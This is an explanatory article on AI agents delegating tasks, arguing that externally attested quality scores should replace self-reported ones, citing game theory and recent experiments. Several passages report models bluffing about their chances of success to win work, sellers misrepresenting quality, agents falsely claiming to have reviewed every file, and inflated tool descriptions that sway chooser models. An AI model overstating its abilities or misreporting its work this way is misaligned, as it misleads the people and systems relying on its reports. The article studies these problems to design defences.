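# Attested quality scores as a replacement for self-reported ones when AI agents delegate tasks

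## What is task delegation among AI agents, and why are self-reported scores doubtful?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out actions such as reading files, running code or buying goods. An agent or a person delegates a task by giving it to another agent instead of doing it. The party that hands out the work is the delegator, and the agent that may receive it is the delegate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework paper from Google DeepMind, describes delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as splitting up work. The delegator therefore takes a risk and needs some reason to trust the delegate.

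Delegating tasks among programs is an older idea than language models. In the Contract Net Protocol, from 1980, one program announces a task, others bid based on what they can do, and the announcer picks the most suitable bidder. Many current systems instead pass work among sub-agents along routes a developer fixed in advance. Choosing a delegate becomes harder when the candidates belong to other people, who earn money if their agent gets the job. The delegator may then know little about a candidate's quality beyond a number the candidate supplied. One proposed remedy is to replace these self-reported scores with attested ones, which somebody other than the candidate measures and signs.

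### One task, from delegator to delegate

Prakash (2026) gives an example from finance in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*. An agent that writes summaries needs another agent to extract numbers from a company's quarterly report. Its full request would be to extract the quarterly revenue figures, use at most 5,000 tokens (the fragments of text by which model providers bill), finish by 18:00 UTC, and report a failure openly if the figures are missing.

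A router, the program or rule that picks a delegate for each task, sits between the summarizing agent and the candidates. The router first collects descriptions of the candidates. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for instance, it fetches a file called an agent card from each candidate's web address. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that under this protocol the router then chooses without human review. The router drops the candidates that lack the skill, cost too much or cannot meet the deadline. Then it weighs the rest on price, speed, privacy and quality, and sends the task to the winner.

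The delegator can measure price and speed directly, but quality is harder to judge, so it relies on a score. Suppose three extraction agents pass the first round of selection at the same price, with quality scores of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. A router that prefers higher scores sends the report to the first. Whether that was a good choice depends on where the 0.95 came from. Prakash notes that it may be an honest benchmark result, or the owner may have inflated it to attract work. The router cannot distinguish the two cases if the score is self-reported, meaning that the delegate or its owner stated it with no outside check.

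Such claims already exist, though the public market is tiny. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid agent cards. One of the cards listed "94.7% accuracy", which they class as an unsupported claim of precision.

### Why a free claim carries little information

Economists call messages that cost the sender nothing "cheap talk". Such messages can be perfectly informative, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) show in *Cheap Talk* with the example of Sally, a job applicant. Her employer has one demanding post and one undemanding post, and does not know how able she is. If an able Sally would enjoy the demanding post and a less able Sally would be miserable in it, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can simply ask her. But if the demanding post pays better and the employer has trouble monitoring performance, she wants that post whatever her ability,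 so her claim to high ability conveys nothing. A delegate that collects a fee for every task it receives, whether or not the work is any good, has a similar incentive to claim high ability.

Most real cases are less extreme, since an owner whose agent takes on hopeless tasks will usually suffer for it somehow. The classic model of these cases comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), who proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a sender with a limited reason to exaggerate will, in equilibrium, reveal only the rough range in which the truth lies. They also proved that communication can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

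Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every owner wants their agent to pass for 0.1 better than it is. Exact scores are then unreliable, because if a delegator subtracted 0.1 from each claim, owners would add 0.2. Owners can still credibly report whether an agent is below or above 0.3. A sensible delegator reads these two messages as the midpoints of their ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. The owner of an agent at exactly 0.3 wants it to pass for 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so owners of weaker agents prefer the lower message and owners of stronger agents the higher one. A third message is impossible because each range must be 0.4 wider than the one below it, and three such ranges would not fit on the scale. The delegator can therefore learn at most whether an agent is above or below 0.3.

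These models assume a listener who knows the speaker's motives. A delegator who knew them would ignore an empty claim. But a router that sorts candidates by reported score doesn't discount such claims, and it can do worse than picking at random, a result that Prakash named the provenance paradox.

Written job applications used to take effort, but a language model can now produce one with almost none. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, simulated a labour market in which applications no longer reveal anything about ability. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Self-reported scores for AI agents have a similar problem, because typing a number into an agent's description has never taken any real effort.

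Unreliable self-reported scores can also reduce the supply of good agents. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains the mechanism with used cars. Sellers know whether their cars are sound but buyers don't, so sound and bad cars sell for the same price, and owners of sound cars keep them. In the paper's worked example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value any car at one and a half times what its owner does. At a price *p*, only owners who value their car below *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2 and is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer. That is less than *p* at any price, so nobody trades, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

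Akerlof's argument about used cars can be applied to extraction agents. An agent that runs a strong model and rereads every table costs its owner more per report than a sloppy one. If routers cannot tell the two apart, both earn the same fee, and the owner of the careful agent has reason to withdraw it or make it cheaper and worse. Akerlof counted the loss of honest business as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose. The analogy is loose because a used-car buyer buys one car, whereas a delegator may send the same agent a thousand reports and learn from the results.

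### Honest error and strategic overstatement

A score can be too high even when nobody benefits from it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software repair tasks. A second copy of the same model, with no payment at stake and no access to the test results, then reviewed each finished repair and estimated the probability that it was correct.

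| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

All three were badly calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities did not match how often they succeeded. A router could still have ranked them correctly if they had all been too optimistic by the same amount, but Gemini 3 Pro came first by its own estimate and last by results. All three models now have successors, and an estimate about a finished repair differs from an advertised score. Still, the example shows that a router can pick the worst candidate even when no dishonesty is involved.

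Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked older models to forecast their success before attempting 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. An honest self-report therefore has some value for deciding which tasks to give a particular agent. But a router has to compare agents, and differences in their optimism distort that comparison. Optimism also affects which jobs an agent accepts. When offered contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, the models made decisions that were roughly rational given their own estimates, but poor because those estimates were too high.

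Strategic overstatement occurs when an agent or its owner reports more ability than it knows the agent has, because a higher report brings in work. It is hard to distinguish from ignorance of the agent's true ability from outside. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, separated the two by telling a language model its true chance of success on each task and rewarding it whenever the user delegated, so ignorance could not explain any difference between the truth and the report. They add that the motive need not be malicious or intended by a developer, since training on human approval has already produced flattering and manipulative behaviour in models. An owner who writes the agent's description by hand has a more obvious motive to overstate, which is to increase sales.

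Honest error and strategic misreporting need different remedies. A delegator can correct for honest error by comparing past estimates with past outcomes and adjusting for the usual gap. Kaddour and colleagues report that such a correction cut the average mismatch between estimate and outcome from 0.42 to 0.01 for GPT-5.2 Codex, although it could not make the model better at telling good repairs from bad ones. But an owner who misreports strategically can raise the claimed score to offset the correction after learning of it. With an outside measurement, the delegator doesn't need to find out which of the two problems it faces.

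### Identity, quality and output

A delegator may want to verify who an agent is, how good it is, or whether a particular piece of its work is correct. People easily confuse these, partly because digital signatures come up in discussions of all three.

Identity concerns who is responsible for an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats the link between an agent and a legal person separately from certification, which covers claims about the agent's properties and abilities. A signature on an agent card can establish who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues warn that a correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims about ability. If a known firm signs the 0.95, the delegator at least knows whom to hold responsible for the score.

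Output means the single result the agent delivers. Some results are easy to check. Chan and colleagues observe that a delegator can run tests on a programming agent's code without knowing how reliable the agent is. Open-ended research is at the other extreme. According to Tomašev and colleagues, it requires either a delegate the delegator already trusts or a lot of expensive oversight. The revenue figures fall somewhere in between. The delegator can quickly check that the divisions add up to the total, but looking up every number in the report means doing most of the task again.

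Asking an agent whether it did the delegated work is a poor substitute for checking. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve models review sets of files and compared their final responses with logs of the files they had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the response either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. This comparison does not require guessing the agent's intentions. It also does not measure the quality of the work, since an agent can skip a file and still give the right answer.

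A quality score describes how well an agent does a certain kind of task, and the delegator needs it before there is any output to inspect. An agent that gets 95 reports in 100 right will still get five wrong, so even an accurate score doesn't replace checking the result when that is practical. The easier the result is to check, the less the score matters, because a delegator can try one agent, reject bad work and move on to the next, though this takes time and adds fees. The score matters most for work that is hard to judge even after delivery.

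### Three remedies

Akerlof listed institutions that grow up around uncertain quality, among them professional licences, brand names and guarantees. Each has a rough counterpart for agents.

In attestation, a party other than the delegate, called the attester, measures the delegate's quality before the task and signs a statement of the delegate's result on a given test at a given time. The delegator then relies on the test and the attester instead of the delegate's word.

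A reputation score combines many parties' reports on a delegate's past work. It requires no special test, but it provides little information about newcomers, and dishonest reports can distort it.

Payment rules resemble a guarantee. They take effect after the task, when the delegate's fee depends on how the result compares with what it promised. If no agent can gain by misreporting under the rule, economists call it a truthful mechanism, and the delegator can keep using self-reported scores.

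## Do AI agents overstate their abilities when it wins them work?

Attestation, reputation and payment rules all add overhead, so they are worth adopting only if overstatement is a real problem. For it to be one, delegates or their owners must overstate their abilities when a higher claim brings in work, and the systems that choose among them must respond to that claim. Researchers have mostly tested these two conditions separately.

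### The Confidence Game

To rule out ignorance as a cause of overstatement, Arghal and colleagues told a language model its true chances of success. They based the experiment on a theory they call the Confidence Game, in which a user faces a series of tasks. She can do each task herself, which takes effort *e* and always works, or pay an AI agent a fee *c*, which is less than *e*, and risk failure. A completed task is worth *r* to her.

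If the user does the task herself, she gets its value *r* minus her effort *e*. If she delegates it to an agent that succeeds with probability *p*, she gets *rp* − *c* on average, where *c* is the fee. Delegating is therefore better when *p* is above 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*. For a task with a value of 10, an effort of 6 and a fee of 2, the threshold is 0.6. If she knew *p*, she would delegate the task at 0.85 and do it herself at 0.15.

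But only the agent knows *p*. In the model, *p* is high for easy tasks and low for hard ones, and the agent tells the user which kind it has. Honest agents report this truthfully, while strategic agents say whatever earns them the most in fees. Agents also differ in ability, which here means how often a task is easy for them. The user pays the fee whether or not the work succeeds, so only the risk of losing her trust restrains a strategic agent. She revises her opinion of the agent after each round, but sees how it performs only when she delegates.

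Honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game (a state in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone). Suppose every agent told the truth and the user knew it. She would then take any claim of high confidence to mean that the task was easy, and would put any failure down to bad luck, since easy tasks sometimes fail too. A strategic agent with a hard task would therefore claim high confidence, because it could collect the fee and lose no trust if it failed.

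How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on what it would lose by failing. If its reputation would survive a failure, it claims high confidence on every hard task. If a single failure could end the user's trust, it has to weigh the current fee against the next one, because admitting that a task is hard forgoes the current fee but avoids a failure the user would see. Suppose each fee is *c*, and the agent puts weight δ on the current round and 1 − δ on the next. A bluff on a task with a 15% chance of success gains δ*c* now and has an 85% chance of losing (1 − δ)*c* later. Bluffing every time is therefore worthwhile if δ is greater than 0.85 × (1 − δ), or above about 0.46. An agent with a lower δ still bluffs on some hard tasks, because if it stopped entirely, the user would go back to forgiving every failure. Lowering δ further doesn't reduce how often it bluffs.

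An agent can also understate its ability by calling an easy task hard. This helps it win work only if the user treats low confidence as at least as good a sign as high confidence. Honest agents make that difficult because they always report easy tasks as easy. Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents can bring it about only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest. Even then, the agents that understate easy tasks also overstate some hard ones. Agents have no reason to understate to a router that simply prefers higher scores.

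### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In the prompt, they explained the payoffs, gave the true chance of success as either 0.85 or 0.15, and asked the model which of the two numbers to report. They also told it how honest and able the user believed the agent to be, and how much the current round counted. They tried 100 combinations of these settings, with 20 easy and 20 hard tasks for each, and got 3,999 valid replies.

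The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it knew it would probably fail. It reported easy tasks truthfully 98% of the time, so nearly all of its misreporting was overstatement.

The theory had predicted even more bluffing. In settings where the best strategy was to bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72% of them. The model also had to state the payoff it expected from each possible report, and its estimates were too pessimistic. When the user was certain to delegate after a high claim, the model estimated the chance at 68% on average. When its stated payoffs for the two reports differed, it chose the report with the higher one 95% of the time. It therefore seems to have bluffed less than predicted because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate, not because it preferred to be honest.

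The researchers also tested the model on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, without telling it its chance of success. They asked each question once outside the game and once inside it, which gave 1,088 pairs of answers.

| Measure | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Excess of confidence over accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
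| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled in the game, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from worse answers rather than higher stated confidence, and the researchers could not establish why accuracy fell. The fourth row is better evidence of strategic reporting. It shows that the model's confidence became only half as useful for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In the game, 56% of its reports were exactly 1.0, so a delegator could learn very little from them.

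### What the bluffing costs

Arghal and colleagues used the measured reports to calculate the user's loss, without running the game with real users. A user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% is due to lost information, which she could not recover even if she knew exactly how the agent misreports. She could avoid the rest by discounting the agent's claims.

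An example shows why knowing about the bluffing helps so little. Suppose all agents are strategic and a user has 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. At the measured rates, the agent would claim high confidence on 98 of the easy tasks and 56 of the hard ones. It would succeed on about 92 of these 154 tasks. That is just under the experiment's 60% threshold for delegating, so a sensible user would do everything herself. She would avoid being cheated but lose the benefit of an agent that could do half of her tasks well.

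More capable agents reduce the damage but don't remove it. If every agent is strategic, the trusting user is better off with no agent unless at least 64% of agents have high ability. Even if all of them do, she loses 36% of the possible gains.

The 68% figure depends heavily on the two-round design. The experiment measured only first-round reports. About two thirds of the loss falls in the second round, where the calculation assumes that strategic agents bluff on every hard task because they have no later work to protect. Arghal and colleagues argue that the second round can stand for all of an agent's future business. But a delegate that expects thousands of tasks from the same delegator gives that delegator far more evidence to judge it by, and how well reputation then restrains the delegate is a separate question.

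The incentive was also artificial, because the prompt told the model that it was "STRATEGIC", that its report did not have to match the truth, and that it should maximise its own payoff. The experiment shows that a model will lie for profit when its instructions permit it, but not how often a delegate with ordinary instructions would lie. Across alternative wordings of the prompt, the model bluffed on 56% to 86% of hard tasks, and the trusting user's loss reached 85%. All these results come from one model that is well behind the current frontier.

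But an agent's owner who wants more business could write nearly the same prompt, and delegators would never see it. So the artificial instructions limit what the results show about models' default behavior much more than what they show about the risks delegators should guard against.

Smyth and colleagues found that most incomplete file reviews came with misleading reports, even though they put no pressure on the agents and gave them no reason to deceive. They tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on files that fitted within each model's working memory. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file, so the false claims concealed worse work. But these agents were describing work they had already been given, and no further jobs depended on their reports. The results show that agents can overstate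 what they have done without competing for work, but the study did not test whether competition makes this worse.

### Sellers that choose what to advertise

Simulated markets more closely resemble a contest for customers. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play both sellers and buyers. Each seller chose what quality to produce and, separately, what quality to advertise. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, but learned the true quality only after paying.

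The platform set prices according to advertised quality. A seller made $4 on an honest high-quality item, $1 on an honest low-quality item, and $6 on a low-quality item advertised as high-quality. A deceived buyer lost $4. With only ratings to restrain them, and without being told to deceive, sellers misrepresented an average of 45.8 out of 357 sales, or about 13%, over five runs. When the researchers questioned the sellers before they acted, all of them showed an intention to exploit the end of the market, when bad ratings would no longer hurt them. The last round of the Confidence Game has the same weakness.

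In a second version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. The deposit for a high-quality claim was $8, enough to turn the $6 profit from a lie into a $2 loss. Misrepresented sales fell to 14 out of about 462, or 3%. However, when the researchers told sellers they were in a price war, deposits made little difference. Sellers misrepresented an average of 8 sales, compared with 9.8 under ratings alone.

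GPT-4o is an old model, and five runs are few. The payoffs were also designed so that lying earned a seller the most on any single sale, so the 13% is weak evidence of how often sellers would lie in a real market. The result does show that models can start overstating quality without permission. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025), by contrast, agents bid for jobs on price and a public rating, so they have no quality claim of their own to inflate.

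### Do inflated descriptions win work?

An owner who writes an agent's description by hand can overstate its abilities even if the agent itself does not. Whether this wins work depends on whoever reads the description. The best evidence comes from tools, which are programs that an agent can call, such as a weather service. The agent usually picks a tool by reading short descriptions that the tools' developers wrote. Delegates can be chosen in the same way. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that under the Agent2Agent protocol, the free text of an agent card goes directly into the input of the model that makes the choice.

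In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (later retitled *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*), Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of changing only a tool's description. For each of 258 requests from a standard benchmark, they paired the one suitable tool with a copy that worked identically but had an edited description. They ran every request with the two tools in both orders because order alone had a large effect. When the descriptions were also identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80% of cases and the second in 14%.

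With several promotional edits combined, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%, a ratio of about twelve to one. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the ratio was about eleven to one. Adding just one boastful sentence produced a ratio of more than seven to one for both models. The effect varied across the ten models in the study, and the overall ratio for the combined edits was only about three to one.

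The experiment showed that descriptions can redirect business, but because the two tools were identical, it couldn't show whether descriptions lead agents to choose worse tools. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested both effects on newer models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Adding praise with no numbers and no information about what a tool could do raised the share of trials in which nano chose that tool from 53% to 96%, and mini's share from 47% to 90%. Adding a checkable specification raised nano's share by 28 points, compared with 44 for praise. For mini, the two had about the same effect.

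Wang then added the praise to tools that could not do the job. Neither model ever chose a tool that lacked the region or language the task required. But when a tool's numerical limit was too low, nano chose it 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it, while mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%. For one task with a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. The tools' descriptions stated these limits truthfully.

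Nano and mini are both small models, and they chose between only two tools at a time. Wang separated numerical limits from other limits after seeing the data, and the main results are provisional until independent raters have checked the wording of the praise. The basic effect still appeared on new kinds of task, at 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. In a less controlled comparison of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the promotional description 18 points more often than an even split, and the other four chose it 31 to 45 points more often. Claude was also the only model whose choices changed noticeably when it was warned that some tools were commercial partners.

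Listing capabilities in fixed fields instead of prose, with the sales language removed, helped more, raising nano's correct choices on numerical limits from 49% to 88%. But Wang points out that someone would still have to verify the fields' contents. Faghih and colleagues likewise conclude that training models to ignore flattering wording would not be enough, because nothing ensures that a description matches what the tool does. They propose giving the chooser information about past behaviour, which a trusted third party could collect.

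Wang models the incentive to exaggerate as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each provider gains by adding praise to its descriptions, whatever its competitors do. If every provider does this, their shares of the work return to where they started and the descriptions become less useful. A provider that stays honest while the others exaggerate loses business.

Buyers with evidence beyond a seller's own claims can be harder to fool. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers, some of them false identities controlled by one deceptive seller that always advertised poor cars as better ones. The deception was built in, so the simulation tested only the buyers, which were Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4. The false sellers took less than 5% of revenue when there were three of them. When there were nine, they took 10% to 17%, far less than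 their share of the listings. The buyers could compare prices with the claimed quality, see ratings and remember their own purchases, whereas a router that sorts new candidates by self-reported scores has none of that history.

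## When is routing on self-reported scores worse than choosing at random?

The provenance paradox occurs when a router that relies on self-reported quality scores does worse than one that picks delegates at random. Random choice uses no information about the delegates, so any useful score should improve on it. Prakash produced the paradox in a simulation, and simple arithmetic explains that result and predicts when the paradox will appear. Prakash then looked for it with real models, but the evidence there is much weaker.

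### The simulation

Prakash gave ten simulated delegates fixed true qualities between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02. The other three added between 0.35 and 0.45, which put their claims above all the honest ones. The quality of a finished task was the delegate's true quality plus a little random noise. Prakash ran 100 tasks under each of three routing rules: pick a delegate at random, pick the one with the highest self-reported score, or pick the one with the highest true quality, which the paper calls attested routing.

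| Routing rule | Mean quality (± standard deviation) | Tasks sent to the best delegate | Tasks sent to an inflating delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.68 ± 0.17 | 6% | 25% |
| Highest self-reported score | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 0% | 100% |
| Highest true quality | 0.95 ± 0.04 | 100% | 0% |

Random choice spread the work across good and bad delegates, so its results varied a lot. Under the other two rules, the results varied no more than the added noise, which suggests that each rule kept choosing a single delegate. The delegate chosen on self-reported scores had a true quality of about 0.55, which is poor but not the worst in the pool, where the lowest was 0.45.

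The loss grows when delegates pass work on to further delegates. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) points out that a chain of three agents that are each right 85% of the time gives a correct final answer only about 61% of the time. If the simulated qualities were success rates, a chain of three randomly chosen delegates would succeed 31% of the time, and a chain chosen on self-reported scores 17%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that every agent in the chain has to be right.

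### The condition

Suppose delegate *i* has true quality *q*ᵢ and reports a score of *q*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, where *b*ᵢ is its inflation. If delegate *k* reports the highest score, a router that picks the top score gets quality *q*ₖ, while random choice gets the mean of all the *q*ᵢ on average. Routing on self-reported scores is therefore worse than choosing at random when *q*ₖ is below that mean.

A below-average delegate can make the highest claim only if it inflates its score by more than the gap between the pool's mean and the best honest claim. In the simulation that gap was 0.95 − 0.68 = 0.27, so no delegate that inflated by less could have caused the paradox. The delegate with a true quality of 0.55 needed to inflate by about 0.40.

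Much less inflation is enough when the delegates are closely matched. Suppose the three extraction agents report scores of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.81, and the last two scores are true. The router does worse than random choice if the first agent's true quality is below 0.845, the average of the other two, so an inflation of 0.11 is enough. The loss is small when the true quality is just below that threshold. At 0.80, for example, the router gets 0.80 instead of the 0.83 that random choice would average. The loss grows as the true quality falls, and at 0.50 the router gets 0.50 instead of 0.73.

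A router can beat random choice and still choose badly. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) defines "routing regret" as the chosen agent's risk of error minus that of the best available agent. In the simulation, with regret measured as the difference in quality instead, it was 0.40 for self-reported scores and 0.27 for random choice. The paper concludes that routing by confidence helps only if confidence tracks competence closely enough.

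### Overconfidence without a motive

The agent that reports the highest score can also be below average because of honest error. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which several copies of one model each propose an answer with a confidence score, and the most confident copy speaks next. No copy had anything to gain by exaggerating. They compared the most confident answer with one picked at random from the same set.

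| Model and subject | Most confident answer correct | Random answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, mathematics | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, biology | 53.2% | 56.9% |
| gemma-4-31B-it, biology | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| gemma-4-31B-it, mathematics | 36.2% | 47.4% |

Choosing by self-reported confidence was barely better than choosing at random in the first setting and worse in the other three. The mathematics result for gpt-oss-120b comes from 4,181 olympiad-style problems, but the copies were usually all right or all wrong, so the choice between their proposals rarely mattered. Even a perfect selector would have scored only 54.9%.

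Each of these scores was for a single answer, whereas an advertised quality score covers an agent's work in general. The copies also used the same model, so the study did not test whether confidence can rank different models. It does show that a router using real models can do worse than random choice even when no agent strategically inflates its scores.

### When everyone inflates

If every delegate adds the same amount to its score, the order doesn't change, and the router still picks the best one. Equal inflation makes routing worse only when scores reach the top of the scale. Suppose all ten simulated delegates added 0.3 and scores were capped at 1. Every delegate with a true quality of 0.7 or more would report 1, and the router would have to choose among them arbitrarily, which is still better than choosing at random from all ten. If each delegate added 0.55, all ten would report 1 and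 the choice would be completely random.

Equal inflation can therefore reduce a router to random choice, but it cannot make it perform worse than that. The paradox requires weak delegates to exaggerate more than strong ones. Weak delegates have more room to exaggerate, since a delegate at 0.95 can add only 0.05 before reaching the top of the scale, while one at 0.45 can add 0.55.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) observed nearly equal inflation in a market of real tools. On each of two platforms, Amazon and Instagram, ten data tools competed to answer 360 questions, such as a product's bestseller rank. The researchers first ran every tool on every product or account to find out which questions it could answer. Language models then rewrote the tools' descriptions over nineteen rounds, instructed only to get their own tool selected more often. The buyers were the coding agents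 Claude Code and Codex, which saw only the descriptions.

When the sellers ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, they increasingly claimed that their tools returned data they did not, and they copied the most popular descriptions until all ten were nearly alike. The buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on the Amazon questions, compared with 28% for random choice, and from 77% to 40% on the Instagram questions, compared with 35% for random choice. The buyers chose the first tool in the list for 61% to 79% of questions. Since the list was in a new random order each time, their choices were in effect mostly random.

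The other four seller models exaggerated less, and buyers' success rate never ended more than seven points below its starting level. In 11 of 16 markets it ended higher, because longer lists of what each tool returned helped buyers tell the capable tools apart. The best tool often lost customers, but mostly to other capable tools. When sellers used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, the best Amazon tool's share of choices fell from about 63% to 21%.

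All the sellers in a given market ran on the same model, so they probably inflated their claims to a similar degree. A real market would mix honest and dishonest owners, and the paradox depends on that mixture. The buyers also read descriptions instead of sorting by a number, so this was an indirect test of score-based routing.

The results of choosing at random can also get worse over time. If uninformative claims drive out good agents, as Mittal expects from Akerlof's argument, the average quality of the pool falls. A router whose performance had already fallen to the level of random choice would then get steadily worse results. The simulation did not model this because it kept true quality fixed.

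### When the router discounts every claim

Correcting self-reported scores doesn't change which delegate ranks first if the router applies the same rule to every score and the rule keeps higher scores above lower ones. For example, the router would choose the same delegate after subtracting 0.4 from every score or halving them all.

Jiang and colleagues show the limits of such a correction. They fitted a curve that converted stated confidence into observed accuracy without ever reversing the order of two scores. For Gemma on mathematics, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.443 to 0.001, but the corrected scores were still nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. When one answer was right and the other wrong, the corrected score favoured the right one 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

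Ignoring the scores completely is the only uniform discount that removes the paradox. It would raise average quality in the simulation from 0.55 to 0.68. A router can always do this, so routing on self-reported scores can be worse than choosing at random only if the router gives the scores too much weight. But ignoring them also discards the honest reports, which are useful when inflation is rare or small.

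A router could also treat very high claims as suspicious. If it knew that exactly three of the ten simulated delegates were inflating their scores and that their claims were the highest, it could skip the top three and choose the fourth, which would be the best delegate. The owners of the inflating delegates would then have reason to claim a little less and hide among the honest ones. To correct each claim by the right amount, the router needs information about that delegate which the delegate does not control, such as a test result or a record of past work.

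### How far the simulation can be trusted

Prakash repeated the simulation in 36 configurations, which combined four shares of dishonest delegates (10%, 30%, 50% and 70%), three levels of inflation and three pool sizes. Self-reported scores did worse than random choice in 10 of them, or 28%. These cases were concentrated among the 18 configurations where at least 30% of delegates were dishonest and inflation was medium or high. Even among those 18, self-reported scores did no worse than random choice in at least eight. They did not match routing on true quality in any configuration.

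The condition explains most of this pattern. Low inflation added 0.10 to 0.15, well short of the 0.27 that a below-average delegate needed in the main simulation. Medium inflation, at 0.25 to 0.35, was borderline, and high inflation, at 0.40 to 0.50, was well above the threshold. These comparisons assume that the other pools had a similar range of quality. Having more dishonest delegates also made it more likely that one of them would overtake the best honest claim.

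The 28% is a share of the configurations Prakash chose to test, so it isn't an estimate of how often the paradox happens in practice. That frequency depends on how many owners inflate their scores, by how much, and how good their agents are. No study has measured these in a working market of agents.

The 0.95 for attested routing is an upper bound on what attestation could achieve, because the simulated router read each delegate's true quality directly. Its "attestations" were therefore free of error, up to date and exactly relevant to the task. Prakash acknowledges that the work includes no system for issuing attestations.

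The paper also mislabels its headline effect size, reporting a Cohen's *d* of 9.51 for attested routing compared with random choice. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the groups' typical spread. For that comparison, the difference is 0.27 and the spread is about 0.12, which gives roughly 2.2. The figure of 9.51 fits attested routing compared with self-reported scores, where the difference is 0.40 and the spread is about 0.042.

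The paper's conclusion cites 9.51 as evidence that self-reported scores do worse than random choice. The correct figure for that claim is 0.98, from the same table. Neither number is much evidence about real agents, because the amount of noise was a setting in the simulation. With twice as much noise, the 9.51 would have been about half as large.

### Tests with real models

In a test outside the simulation, Prakash used Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a second copy of Haiku instructed to answer in one or two sentences. The restricted copy's self-reported quality score was 0.95, compared with 0.85 for Sonnet and 0.80 for ordinary Haiku. On ten reasoning tasks, graded from 1 to 10, routing on self-reported scores always chose the restricted copy and averaged 8.90. Random choice and attested routing, which always chose Sonnet, both averaged 9.30.

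The gap of 0.4 is a total of four points over ten tasks. Prakash doesn't report the spread of the scores, so nobody can test the gap directly. If the two sets of scores are treated as independent samples, their standard deviations would have to be below about 0.43 points for the gap to be significant at the usual 5% level. The set-up also guaranteed that the restricted copy would win the work, so the experiment tested only whether very short answers would get lower grades.

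Attested routing and random choice tied at 9.30, so the test offers no evidence that attested scores beat random choice. Sonnet did no better than the random mix even though it was also the judge and so graded its own answers under attested routing. If random choice used the three models equally often, ordinary Haiku would have had to average 9.70 to produce the tie, which is higher than Sonnet's average. Either Sonnet was not the best delegate for these tasks, or the grades were too noisy and too close to the maximum to show a difference.

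Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, ran a larger test with a more realistic task. A coordinating agent had to assign a contract review to a legal, a commercial or a general reviewer, based on what each said about itself. Only the legal reviewer could read the company policies needed to spot the most serious defect. Ten models took turns playing all the roles. The legal reviewer got 37.9% of 240 assignments, compared with the third expected from random choice. Under the standard conditions it got 7 out of 30, but random choice would give it 7 or fewer about one time in six.

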